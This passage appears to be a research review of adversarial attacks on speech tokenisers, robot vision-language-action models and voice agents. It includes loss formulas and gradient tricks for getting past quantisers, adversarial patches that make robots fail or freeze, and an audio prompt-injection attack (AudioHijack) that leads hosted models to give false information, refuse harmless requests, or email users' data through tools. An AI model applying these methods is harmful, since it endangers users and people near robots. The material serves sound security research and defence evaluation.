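S3Tokenizer's margins gave no protection because its encoder amplified the attack. The attack changed the waveform by 15% of its size but the encoder's output by 152%, nearly ten times as much. This changed about 99.7% of the tokens. In a smaller test, random noise of the same energy changed only 56% of the tokens.

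Zhang and colleagues then played the altered recordings to systems whose weights the attack had not used. They counted word errors, which can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors too. On recordings of a single English speaker, the rates were:

| Speech recogniser | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (encoder used in the attack) | 2.1% | 2.2% | 111.4% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.2% | 2.7% | 63.6% |
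| iFlytek | 3.6% | 3.8% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 2.2% | 6.7% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% |
| Doubao | 3.5% | 3.7% | 20.0% |

The attack also transferred to models that combine audio with a language model. The word error rate of Qwen2-Audio, which uses continuous features, rose from 3.0% to 97.3%. When four such models answered questions about recordings, their average quality score fell from 7.58 to 5.48.

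Attacks transferred far better here than they had for jailbreak images, probably because destroying the meaning of speech is easier than making a particular model write a particular reply. Zhang and colleagues also found that gradients from different encoders point partly in the same directions. A change along a single shared direction raised HuBERT's word error rate to 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack.

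Rounding the waveform to fewer levels, the audio equivalent of reducing an image's colours, helped only a little. It lowered VibeVoice-ASR's word error rate on a set of English recordings from 103.9% to 73.4%. The best defence tested, which used a generative model to clean the recording, lowered the rate to 21.6%.

The noise was audible, and listeners rated the sound quality of the attacked recordings at 3.0 out of 5, although they could still follow the words. Zhang and colleagues say they aimed to keep the recordings usable, not to make the noise imperceptible.

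### Tokenisers that resist noise

*StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary noise changes many speech tokens. Averaged over several kinds of noise, the difference between the clean and noisy token sequences was 20% for a HuBERT tokeniser with 500 clusters, 26% for S3Tokenizer and 31% for the tokeniser in GLM-4-Voice. Finer quantisation increased the difference for SpeechTokenizer, from 27% with one codebook to 62% with eight.

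Their own tokeniser lowered the figure to 10% by taking a majority vote among five branches. Each branch converts the same encoder output into 13 numbers and records whether each is positive or negative as a binary digit. The majority decides each digit, and the 13 digits together identify one of 8,192 tokens. If noise flips a digit in one or two branches, the majority stays the same.

Voting is a good answer to random noise, but an attacker can move the shared encoder output far enough to change most of the branches together. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to recognise spoken commands from each tokeniser's output. It learned from clean recordings only. The scores, where higher is better, were:

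| Tokeniser | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAC | 28.3 | 5.6 | 14.6 |
| DAC | 25.1 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| X-Codec 2 | 20.1 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer | 54.1 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken, before quantisation | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| StableToken, after quantisation | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |
| ROSETok | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, fine-tuned on attacks | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

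XY-Tokenizer and StableToken performed well under random noise but poorly under the attack. SNAC, DAC and X-Codec 2 scored so low on clean speech that their results under attack are not very informative.

Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder of their own robust tokeniser, ROSETok, on noisy speech to produce vectors close to those from Whisper's encoder, so that noise would change the meaning as little as possible. They did not try to keep every token the same, since a changed token can still carry the right meaning. Fine-tuning on 2,000 attacked recordings then raised the score under attack from 62.4 to 77.9, with almost no loss on clean speech.

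The 77.9 probably overstates ROSETok's robustness, because the fine-tuning and the test used the same attack, which relied on other encoders' gradients instead of ROSETok's. An attacker with ROSETok's weights could target it directly, and several medical image tokenisers with fine-tuned encoders failed badly when attacked this way. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating ROSETok as a complete defence. Its scores also come from the vectors before quantisation, so any robustness they show comes from the encoder.

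### Were discrete front ends harder to attack?

Speech models that read audio as tokens should arguably be safer than those that use continuous features. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) points out that continuous features keep more detail about the voice and so give audio more ways to affect meaning. Peng and colleagues suggest that discrete tokens may also preserve more of the safety training that a language model received on text, which would help against harmful spoken requests whether or not the attacker used gradients. But they also found that two token-based models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, were less likely to comply with harmful requests when spoken than when written partly because the models handled audio poorly, which can make a model look safer than it is.

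The strongest evidence on the quantiser itself comes from the two StableToken rows, which use the same encoder and the same attacked recordings. The attack lowered the score by 61.7 points before quantisation and 63.1 points after it, so the quantiser gave no visible protection. It also lowered the score on clean speech by nearly six points. This comparison covers only one task and one tokeniser, but it isolates the effect of quantisation better than comparing SpeechGPT with Qwen2-Audio, which differ in far more than their tokens. Discrete tokens can also reduce performance when there is no attack. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) found that HuBERT tokens did significantly worse than continuous HuBERT features on recordings with background noise and varied accents.

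Transfer attacks give mixed evidence on whether discrete tokens protect speech models. Chen and colleagues made jailbreak recordings on eight continuous models and tried them on other models, counting an attack as successful if any of ten attempts worked. Averaged over the models used to make the recordings, the success rate was 12% against SpeechGPT and 24% against ICHIGO, another discrete model. Against the continuous models, it ranged from 2% for Qwen2-Audio to 67% for SALMONN. Both discrete models fall well inside that range, even though every recording was made on a continuous model, which may have made transfer to discrete models harder.

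The missing gradient did make discrete models more work to attack. Chen and colleagues ran their direct gradient attack only on continuous models, because it needs exact gradients, and relied on transfer for the rest. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reduced this obstacle in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* by replacing the hard choice of token with differentiable sampling, which let one attack cover discrete, continuous and hybrid models.

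## OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST: robot models that write actions as tokens

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually build VLAs from language models, which already output tokens, so many VLAs output movements as tokens too. Chameleon and SpeechGPT have a quantiser between the attacker's input and the loss, but three widely used open VLAs, OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST, take in the camera image as continuous features. Only their actions are discrete, which leaves the attacker's gradient intact. OpenVLA failed almost every simulated task when gradient-optimised patches were placed in the camera's view. Similar attacks did less harm to the other two models, but nobody has shown that their action tokens are the reason.

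### Turning a movement into a token

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a model with seven billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. For each camera image, the model outputs seven numbers: three for how far the robot's hand should move along each axis, three for how far it should rotate, and one for the gripper. The developers split each number's range into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token. The range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, so a few extreme movements can't widen the bins.

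Suppose the range, after rescaling, is −1 to 1, and the correct movement is 0.30. Each bin is 2/256 ≈ 0.0078 wide. The movement is 1.30 above the bottom of the range, or 166.4 bin widths, so it falls in bin 166 (counting from 0). If the robot moves by the middle value of that bin, it moves 0.3008. If the full range is 4 centimetres, the next bin would move the hand only 0.16 millimetres further.

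SpatialVLA (Qu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses three tokens for each step: one for the hand's movement in all three dimensions, one for its rotation and one for the gripper. Its bins are narrower where movements are common in the training data. *SCALE* (2026) reports vocabularies of 4,096 tokens for movement, 4,096 for rotation and 2 for the gripper. SpatialVLA predicts four steps at a time, so it writes 12 tokens per image.

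Simple bins work poorly for fast, dexterous tasks. A robot doing these needs new commands many times a second, and each command barely differs from the one before, so a model can do well in training by copying the last token. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, therefore compressed a whole sequence of movements before turning it into tokens:

1. Rescale each dimension so that most training values lie between −1 and 1.
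2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the sequence as a sum of slow and fast waves. JPEG does the same with images.
3. Multiply the size of each wave by a scaling factor (10 in their experiments) and round it to a whole number.
4. Compress these whole numbers with byte-pair encoding, a method from text processing that gives frequent combinations a token of their own.

Suppose the hand should move by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in four consecutive steps. The transform, in its standard form, gives waves of size 0.50, −0.22, 0 and −0.02. Multiplying these by 10 and rounding gives 5, −2, 0 and 0. The two zeros compress into very little space. Reversing the process gives movements of 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, close to the original.

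A FAST token stands for one or more wave sizes, possibly from several dimensions, rather than a fixed movement. Changing it can alter the whole sequence. π0-FAST combines this tokeniser with π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The original π0 uses flow matching instead of action tokens, starting from random noise and refining it into a continuous movement over several steps.

### The path from pixels to action tokens

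In OpenVLA, the image passes through two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and a small network maps their output into the language model's input space. The language model computes a probability for every bin. As with other output tokens, the attacker's loss uses these probabilities, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the step that picks a bin.

OpenVLA trains its model with a loss on the probabilities of the action tokens, and finds that good performance depends on training the image encoders as well. Useful gradients therefore travel from the action tokens back to the encoders in ordinary training, and an attacker only has to extend them to the pixels.

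### Attacks that aim at a physical movement

The bins do make it harder for an attacker to control how far the robot moves. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of one chosen token, so it treats all wrong bins the same. An attack that only makes the correct bin unlikely may succeed by shifting the choice to a neighboring bin, which hardly changes the movement. A loss based on the distance moved would avoid this, but that distance depends on which bin the software picks, and the choice has no useful derivative.

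Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, dealt with this in three attacks on OpenVLA. Their Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) replaces the chosen bin with an average of all the bins, weighted by probability:

y_soft = Σ p_b · y_b

Here y_b is the value of bin b and p_b is its probability. The attack minimises (y_soft − y_far)², where y_far is the end of the range farther from the correct movement.

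If the correct movement is 0.30, the farther end of the range is −1. Suppose the attack has raised the probability of the bin at −1 to 0.1 and left 0.9 on the bin at 0.30. The average weighted by probability is 0.17, although the robot would still move by 0.30. The loss has improved before the movement has changed, so the attacker knows the search is going in the right direction.

An average can be misleading because equal weights on −1 and 1 give 0, a movement to which the model assigns little probability. UADA largely avoids this problem by aiming at the end of the range. The average can get very close to −1 only if nearly all the probability is on bins near −1, so the robot's actual movement will almost certainly be extreme too. Images made for Chameleon with the embedding shortcut had no such safeguard and stopped working once the real quantiser was restored.

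The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) uses only the three numbers for the hand's position. If a is the correct movement and a′ the movement under attack, it minimises

α · cos(a′, a) + β / ‖a′ − a‖

where α and β set the balance between the two terms. The cosine term turns the hand away from the correct direction, and the other term pushes the movement further from the correct one. Wang and colleagues' description of UPA doesn't specify what replaces the chosen bins in the gradient, but the weighted average from UADA would work.

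The Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) needs no substitute. It uses cross-entropy to raise the probability of a bin the attacker chooses. In the tests, the attacker chose the bin for zero, which stops the arm from moving along one or more axes.

All three attacks optimise a patch, a small square in the camera's view. The attacker can choose any colours inside the patch but can't alter the rest of the image. Wang and colleagues tested the patches on LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated tasks in four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the tasks with no patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. With patches made on a LIBERO version of the model, it failed 89.7% under UPA and up to 100% under both UADA and TMA.

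Wang and colleagues also ran a plain attack that used cross-entropy to push the model away from the correct tokens, and OpenVLA failed at least 99.5% of the tasks. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail therefore hardly needs UADA's weighted average. UADA did cause bigger errors, which for movement along the first axis averaged 21.0% of the largest possible error, compared with 14.1% for the plain attack. Its patches also worked better on other versions of the model. When patches made on the original OpenVLA with real-world images were tried on the version for LIBERO's Object tasks, that version failed 98.8% of the tasks under UADA and 60.8% under the plain attack.

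Changing a token did not always cause a failure. When TMA blocked only the rotation around the first axis, the average failure rate was 67.6%, probably because many of the tasks don't need that rotation.

### The AttackVLA benchmark

In November 2025, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, compared attacks on all three token-writing models. Their success rates, averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks, were:

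| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | Robot fails the task | 100% | 39.45% | not run |
| UPA | Robot fails the task | 94.15% | 43.55% | not run |
| TMA | Robot fails the task | 100% | 54.65% | 24.75% |
| PGD | Robot stays still | 17.00% | 20.10% | 2.45% |
| FreezeVLA | Robot stays still | 95.40% | 73.32% | 59.80% |
| RoboGCG | Robot stays still | 79.05% | 6.92% | 0% |

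PGD is projected gradient descent on the image, and RoboGCG adapts the text attack GCG to robot instructions.

The failure rates in the top three rows include tasks that the robot would have failed anyway, and Li and colleagues don't report matching failure rates without an attack. However, they did test models with a planted backdoor when the trigger was absent, and SpatialVLA failed 39% to 43% of the tasks, while π0-FAST failed 22% to 25%. If the ordinary models did no better, UADA and UPA had almost no effect on SpatialVLA, and TMA had almost none on π0-FAST.

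The backdoor training may have made the models worse, however, in which case the attacks did more harm than this comparison suggests. Even if the ordinary models never failed without an attack, TMA raised SpatialVLA's failure rate by at most 55 percentage points and π0-FAST's by at most 25. It raised OpenVLA's by more than 75 points, based on the 23.5% failure rate that Wang and colleagues measured without a patch. OpenVLA was therefore much easier to attack with this method.

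The rates for keeping the robot still are easier to interpret, because a working robot rarely stands still for a whole trial. They seem to come from an earlier paper, *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), since every PGD and FreezeVLA figure matches one there. The benchmark therefore probably doesn't independently confirm the earlier results. *AttackVLA* names the third model as π0-FAST, whereas *FreezeVLA* lists it as π0 with continuous outputs. But *FreezeVLA* also describes freezing this model with a token that ends the action sequence, which fits π0-FAST better.

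The FreezeVLA attack changes each colour value in the image by at most 4/255 to raise the probability of a token that means inaction. This is a "do nothing" token for OpenVLA and the token that ends the sequence for SpatialVLA and π0-FAST. The attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know what instruction the user will give, so the image must work with many instructions. The attack starts with 20 instructions and replaces words with synonyms to find wordings that make the robot harder to freeze. It then optimises the image against all of them at once.

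Plain PGD did badly because it optimised the image for a single instruction and was tested on a different one. When FreezeVLA optimised the image for 20 randomly chosen instructions together, PGD's attack success rate rose from 17.0% to 92.0% on OpenVLA, from 20.1% to 49.0% on SpatialVLA, and from 2.5% to 25.4% on π0-FAST. The action tokens were the same in both tests, so the low figures for plain PGD are not evidence that the tokens block gradients.

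Athalye and colleagues listed it as a warning sign of gradient masking when a larger budget does not make an attack more successful. FreezeVLA's results on SpatialVLA also lack this sign. The attack's success rate was close to zero at a budget of 1/255, rose steeply by 4/255 and averaged more than 95% at 8/255 and 16/255. An attack with a useless gradient would not improve this much with a larger budget.

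### Whether simple bins make a model easier to attack

Li and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to the action tokeniser, and suggest that simpler bins make a model more vulnerable. RoboGCG's results give this some support. The attack changes only the text, so differences between the image encoders can't directly explain why it succeeded on 79% of OpenVLA trials but failed completely on π0-FAST. In addition, UADA relies on each token representing one value on an ordered scale, and FAST tokens don't work that way.

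But the three models differ in many other ways:

- OpenVLA uses the language model Llama 2, whereas the other two build on versions of Google's PaliGemma.
- OpenVLA has two image encoders. SpatialVLA has one and adds an estimate of how far away each part of the scene is.
- OpenVLA plans one step at a time, and the other two plan several.
- π0 normally uses a second camera on the robot's wrist, while OpenVLA sees the scene from one fixed camera.

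SpatialVLA doesn't fit the explanation easily, because Li and colleagues also class it as a model with bins. UADA's success rate therefore fell by 60 points between two models that both use bins. SpatialVLA's bins are more elaborate, so this doesn't refute the suggestion, but a difference in the cameras, encoders or language models could explain the drop just as well. The target also varied in the freezing attacks. To end its sequence immediately, a model only has to output a single token, and how easily an attacker can trigger this depends on how the model learned to use that token.

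Li and colleagues report no results for UADA and UPA on π0-FAST because they couldn't run these attacks, which both need a movement value for each token. The missing results are therefore not evidence for or against the model's robustness. An attacker could get round this requirement by training a small network to predict the movement from the language model's output, much as Rando and colleagues trained a shortcut for Chameleon. *UniTexture* (2026) is more direct and defines the attacker's target in each model's own action format, whether tokens or flow matching.

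A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same data with the same cameras, one with simple bins and the other with FAST, and attack both. As of November 2026, no such experiment appears to have been published. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) compares tokenisers within a single framework, but only on ordinary task success. With one way of generating actions, success rose from 27.1% with simple bins to 49.8% with bins for wave sizes. The two copies in an attack experiment would therefore probably start from different failure rates, so the experiment would have to report how much each rate increased.

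### Attacking the camera features alone

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which does not use the robot's actions. EDPA needs the weights of the encoders but not those of the main language model, and it needs no information about the robot or its tokens. It optimises a patch using a loss with two parts. One part moves the image features away from those of the clean image, like the feature attacks on image tokenisers. The other changes how closely the image features match the words of the instruction.

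The researchers used patches of 50 by 50 pixels in images of 224 by 224, or about 5% of the picture. Averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks, the failure rates were:

| Model | Actions | Cameras | No patch | Random patch | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Tokens | 1 | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Continuous | 2 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | Continuous | 2 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

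On OpenVLA, UADA and UPA each reached about 97%, slightly less than EDPA, which doesn't use the action tokens. An attacker can therefore ignore those tokens without making the attack less effective.

Of the models here, OpenVLA-OFT is the closest to a version of OpenVLA without action tokens. Its developers started from OpenVLA, replaced the tokens with continuous outputs and added a wrist camera. The EDPA attack still raised its failure rate by 62 percentage points. OpenVLA's failure rate rose by 75 points, reaching the maximum of 100%, while π0's rose by only 31. Both OpenVLA-OFT and π0 output continuous actions, so the large gap between them must have another cause.

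Xu and colleagues think the cause is the encoders' training data. Their patches look like parts of a robot arm, as do some of those made by Wang and colleagues. OpenVLA learned mostly from a fixed camera that always had the arm in view, and its encoders may have become too dependent on the arm's appearance. π0's robot training included wrist-camera images from the start, while OpenVLA-OFT got them only later. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) supports this explanation with an analysis of a model's internal features under attack. A UADA patch created strong robot-like features where the patch was and suppressed them where the arm really was. Although the attack targeted only the actions, it worked by making the model misjudge the position of its own arm. This suggests that OpenVLA's main weakness is in how it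 processes images rather than in its action bins.

The second camera may also make the attack harder, because it gives the model more information. Xu and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each camera's image, since they could not work out how one patch would look from both. A single physical patch might therefore do less harm to a two-camera robot than the table shows.

Their defence retrains OpenVLA's image encoder to give nearly the same features with or without a patch, much as Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained image tokenisers. The average failure rate under EDPA fell from 100% to 65.8%, and a random patch no longer did noticeable harm. The failure rate without a patch rose by only 1.6 percentage points. The defence was less effective against UADA, which still caused 78.3% of tasks to fail. Since the training used EDPA patches, this may be another case of an end-to-end attack exploiting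 weaknesses that a feature attack misses.

### Tests on physical robots

On a real robot, a patch has to work despite printing, changes in lighting and the arm's movement. Wang and colleagues tested a UADA patch on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, in 100 trials of grasping, placing and moving objects. The attack succeeded in just over 43% of trials, compared with 100% in simulation, and caused erratic movements that could injure someone nearby.

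Li and colleagues printed a TMA patch and placed it in front of a Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST. The robot failed 42.5% of the trials, and in one example it lost control and crashed into a bin. But the patch may not have caused most of these failures. The only figure for this robot without an attack comes from backdoored versions of the model, which succeeded in 60% of trials when no trigger was present. If the ordinary model did equally well, it would have failed 40% of the trials without a patch. In simulation, the TMA attack succeeded only 24.75% of the time on the same model, and a printed patch would normally do worse than a simulated one.

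The clearest physical evidence is for models with continuous actions. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised the surface pattern of a small ball without using the models' gradients, and placed the ball in the workspace of a two-armed robot. To optimise the pattern, they made a small random change to all of it, tried that change and its opposite in a simulator, and moved the pattern towards whichever did more harm. The ball reduced average success by 31.2% to 39.9% for π0 and RDT, another model with continuous actions. In cluttered scenes, success fell to about 2%. They report that 81% to 82% of the effect carried over from the simulator to the real robot.

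Yang and colleagues searched by trial and error because they considered the models' internal gradients inaccessible. π0's weights are public, so avoiding its gradients was a matter of convenience. *DRIFT* (2026) optimises patches against the steps in which flow-matching models refine noise into a movement. Trial-and-error search would work equally well on a model with action tokens, because it only compares what the robot does.

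The attack in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) can't depend on action tokens either. The attacker has only the public vision-language model that developers built the VLA from. That model has never produced a robot action, so the patch has to exploit how the model processes images.

### Robot models that also tokenise the camera image

A few VLAs turn the camera image into discrete tokens before the language model reads it, and in these a quantiser does stand between the attacker and the loss. WorldVLA starts from Chameleon, and UniVLA starts from Emu3. Both can predict future images as well as actions, which is the main reason for using image tokens. (A different model, also called UniVLA, reads continuous image features and learns discrete codes for its actions.)

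As of November 2026, no gradient attack on either model appears to have been published. *FreezeVLA* discusses WorldVLA as related work but doesn't include an attack on it. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) addresses whether weaknesses carry over between robot models that represent the world and generate actions in different ways, so researchers have begun to look beyond models like OpenVLA.

An evaluator who ran UADA or TMA on WorldVLA without changing the code would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model resists gradient attacks. The true gradient would be zero at the image tokeniser, so the patch would stay at its random starting values. A proper test would pass the gradient through the tokeniser with a straight-through estimator or a trained shortcut. It could also use EDPA's approach and attack the encoder's output before quantisation.

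Tokens might still limit what a small patch can do. Chameleon's tokeniser uses one token for each block of 16 by 16 pixels, so a patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about ten tokens. With 8,192 possible values each, those tokens carry about 130 bits, whereas continuous features could take any value the encoder can produce. The patch could also change the tokens around it, because the encoder uses pixels from more than one block to compute each token. Margins are unlikely to help much inside the patch, where the attacker can choose any colours.

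Making a robot fail also takes much less precision than jailbreaking a model. In Xu and colleagues' tests, even a patch of random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 25.3% to 46.7%, and the feature attacks on UniTok and S3Tokenizer did severe damage without aiming for any particular output. A patch that only scrambled the tokens near the robot's hand might be enough. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) reports that JPEG compression, which also rounds away detail before the image reaches the model, has given only limited protection against patches on robot models. An image tokeniser discards far more detail than JPEG usually does, but WorldVLA has to keep the positions of the arm and the objects to work, and the successful patches disguised those positions.

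## Deployed products and models with hidden weights

Attackers usually can't see a commercial chatbot's weights. This hides the gradient more thoroughly than a quantiser does, because a straight-through estimator can bypass a quantiser but can't make up for missing weights. Attacks on deployed products have mostly succeeded when the attacker had a close copy of the model, wanted only to disrupt it, or didn't need a gradient. There is little evidence that discrete tokens affected the outcomes. In the best-known demonstration, altered recordings made voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral take unauthorised actions, but those agents read audio as continuous features and run on models with public weights.

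### How AudioHijack gets a gradient through a tokeniser

The demonstration used AudioHijack, the 2026 attack that Chen and colleagues tested on discrete, continuous and hybrid audio models. It is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an honest user then passes to a model. Here the material is a recording, such as a meeting that the user wants transcribed. The attacker can alter the recording but doesn't know what the user will ask, and the user should not hear anything wrong.

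Chen and colleagues made the recordings on open models, using their weights. In the models that read audio as tokens, they couldn't copy the gradient straight across the quantiser, for the same reason as in Chameleon, but AudioHijack needs no shortcut network. Like the attack by Prescott and colleagues on audio codecs, it blends the tokens, giving each a weight that depends on how close its codebook vector c_k is to the encoder's output e:

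w_k = exp( (−‖e − c_k‖ + g_k) / τ ) / Σ_j exp( (−‖e − c_j‖ + g_j) / τ )

Here g_k is random noise, which varies the weights from one step to the next, and τ controls how evenly they are spread. The formula above is the standard version, because the one in the paper takes the logarithm of the negative distance, which is undefined. The blend Σ w_k · v_k, where v_k is the language model's own vector for token k, changes smoothly as the recording changes.

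The attack uses the blend only to compute the gradient. In the forward pass, the language model receives the vector of a single token, as it would in normal use. Suppose the codebook is {0, 1}, τ is 1 and there is no noise. Token 1 has a weight of 0.450 at e = 0.40 and 0.475 at e = 0.45. The model receives token 0 both times, but the attacker can see from the weights which way to move. The Chameleon images had relied on blends in the forward pass too, and many stopped working with the real tokeniser.

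The quantiser did add some work. Chen and colleagues ran the search for 3,000 steps on discrete models and 2,000 on the others.

Because they couldn't know what a user would ask, they optimised each recording against 100 user instructions and added a loss term that draws the model's attention towards the recording. To make the change hard to notice, they passed the sound through short filters that imitate the echo of a room, rather than adding noise.

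### Results on 13 open models

Chen and colleagues tested each recording on 100 instructions that they had not used to make it. For five kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing harmless requests and giving false information, the average success rate across all 13 models was between 84% and 94%. They tested a sixth kind, the misuse of tools such as web search and email, on only three models, all of which use continuous features. The success rate in these tool tests was between 79% and 96%. The paper gives that range as its overall result, although both ends come from the tool tests.

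Nine of the 13 models take audio as continuous features, three take it as discrete tokens, and one, Kimi-Audio, uses both. The attack success rate on SpeechGPT, a discrete model, was between 15% and 42%, depending on the misbehaviour. The rate for the other 12 models, including the other two discrete ones, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, averaged more than 90%.

Chen and colleagues attribute SpeechGPT's resistance to its small vocabulary of about 1,000 audio tokens, which they say limits the search. The other two discrete models have more than 16,300. But SpeechGPT uses many more tokens per second. *UniAudio-Token* (2026) reports that GLM-4-Voice's tokeniser produces 12.5 tokens per second from a codebook of 16,384, which comes to 175 bits per second. SpeechGPT receives up to about 500 bits per second, so an attacker has more possible inputs to choose from than on GLM-4-Voice.

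A better explanation may be that a small codebook tends to have wide cells, so a change that has to sound like an echo might be too small to move SpeechGPT's features into the cells the attacker needs. Kang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues did better against SpeechGPT when they could add audible noise, with success rates of 60% and 89% respectively, though they had different goals. If wide cells are the reason, SpeechGPT's tokeniser gives some protection against an attacker who has to stay unnoticed. But the gradient estimate may also work less well with a coarse codebook, and SpeechGPT is an old model that may be harder to steer. Chen and colleagues don't report whether allowing a larger change would have raised the success rate on SpeechGPT, as it should if wide cells were the obstacle.

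### The voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral

For the test on commercial services, Chen and colleagues chose 50 recordings for each misbehaviour that had worked on their own copies of the open models, and sent them to three hosted ones. The recordings for Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral Mini came from the open versions of those same models. The recordings for Voxtral Small, a larger Mistral model, came from Voxtral Mini. The success rates were:

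| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Giving false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Taking on a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The unauthorised actions included searching the web, downloading a file from an address the attacker chose, and emailing a user's information. The researchers selected recordings that had already worked locally, so the rates measure how well successful attacks transfer. A recording that had not been tested locally would succeed somewhat less often.

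None of the three models has a quantiser between the recording and the language model. *Voxtral* (2025) describes an encoder derived from the speech recogniser Whisper, followed by a small network that combines every four encoder output vectors into one and passes the result to the language model. Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a different encoder, also connected to the language model by a small network. Every step in both designs is differentiable. The attack on the commercial agents is therefore not evidence of whether a tokeniser would have stopped it.

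AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, explains that generative audio models map each snippet of sound to the closest token, that this disrupts the attacker's search, and that the researchers found a way round it. It then reports the success against Microsoft and Mistral. All of this is true of the study as a whole, but readers could easily miss that the attack on those two companies' models did not use the method for getting round the tokeniser.

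The test also provides little evidence about whether secrecy protects a model, because the weights of both Voxtral models and Phi-4-Multimodal are public. Mistral released the Voxtral weights itself. The attackers didn't know how the hosted services format their tool instructions, but they could run almost everything else on their own hardware. The Voxtral Small test comes closest to an attack on a hidden model, because the researchers didn't use that model's weights. The attack succeeded less often than on Voxtral Mini for all six misbehaviours. The largest relative fall, from 52% to 14%, was in getting the model to reproduce an exact link.

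### The companies' responses and the defences

Chen and colleagues reported the weaknesses to Mistral and Microsoft. Mistral did not reply to IEEE Spectrum's request for comment. Microsoft stressed in a statement that the study had used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself" and that developers can add further layers of protection around it. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* also carries the statement.

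Microsoft has a point, because Chen and colleagues tested models through their programming interfaces, with tools they had defined themselves, and did not test phones or speakers. Futurism's scenario, in which a podcast hijacks a smart speaker and exposes the owner's bank accounts, goes beyond what they tested. An extra layer can also help. On its own, Voxtral Mini completed a two-step task, reading a calendar and emailing its contents, only 59% of the time, mainly because it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email. A product that always required confirmation would stop many such attacks, regardless of how the model reads audio.

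Most of the other defences did little:

- A warning in the prompt, with examples of injected instructions, lowered success by less than seven percentage points for most misbehaviours.
- Asking the model whether its reply matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies.
- Hiding some of the audio from the model and checking how much its output changed worked better, but at the setting where both kinds of error were equally common, each was still between 21% and 36%.
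- Distorting the recording, for instance by rounding its values to fewer levels, and looking for a change in the output was hardly better than guessing.

The exception was a detector that measures how the model divides its attention between the recording and the user's request. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the attackers knew about the detector and pulled the model's attention less strongly, it caught only 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten points. A company can run such a detector on a model whose weights it keeps secret, because the company itself has the weights.

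Longer recordings are also harder to attack. With 15 seconds altered, the success rate on Gemma-3n fell from 97% in a one-minute recording to 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds brought it back up to 89%.

### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

An attacker without a model's weights can make an attack image on an open model and hope that it transfers. Jailbreak images made on Chameleon did not work on other models, but the most thorough study of transfer suggests that this is not a benefit of tokens.

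In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models, mostly from the Prismatic family. The models read images through standard encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, which output continuous features. The researchers optimised each image to make a model give harmful answers to many different requests. Every image worked on the model it was optimised against, usually after fewer than 500 optimisation steps, but had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or language model with the attacked model.

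An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on every model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

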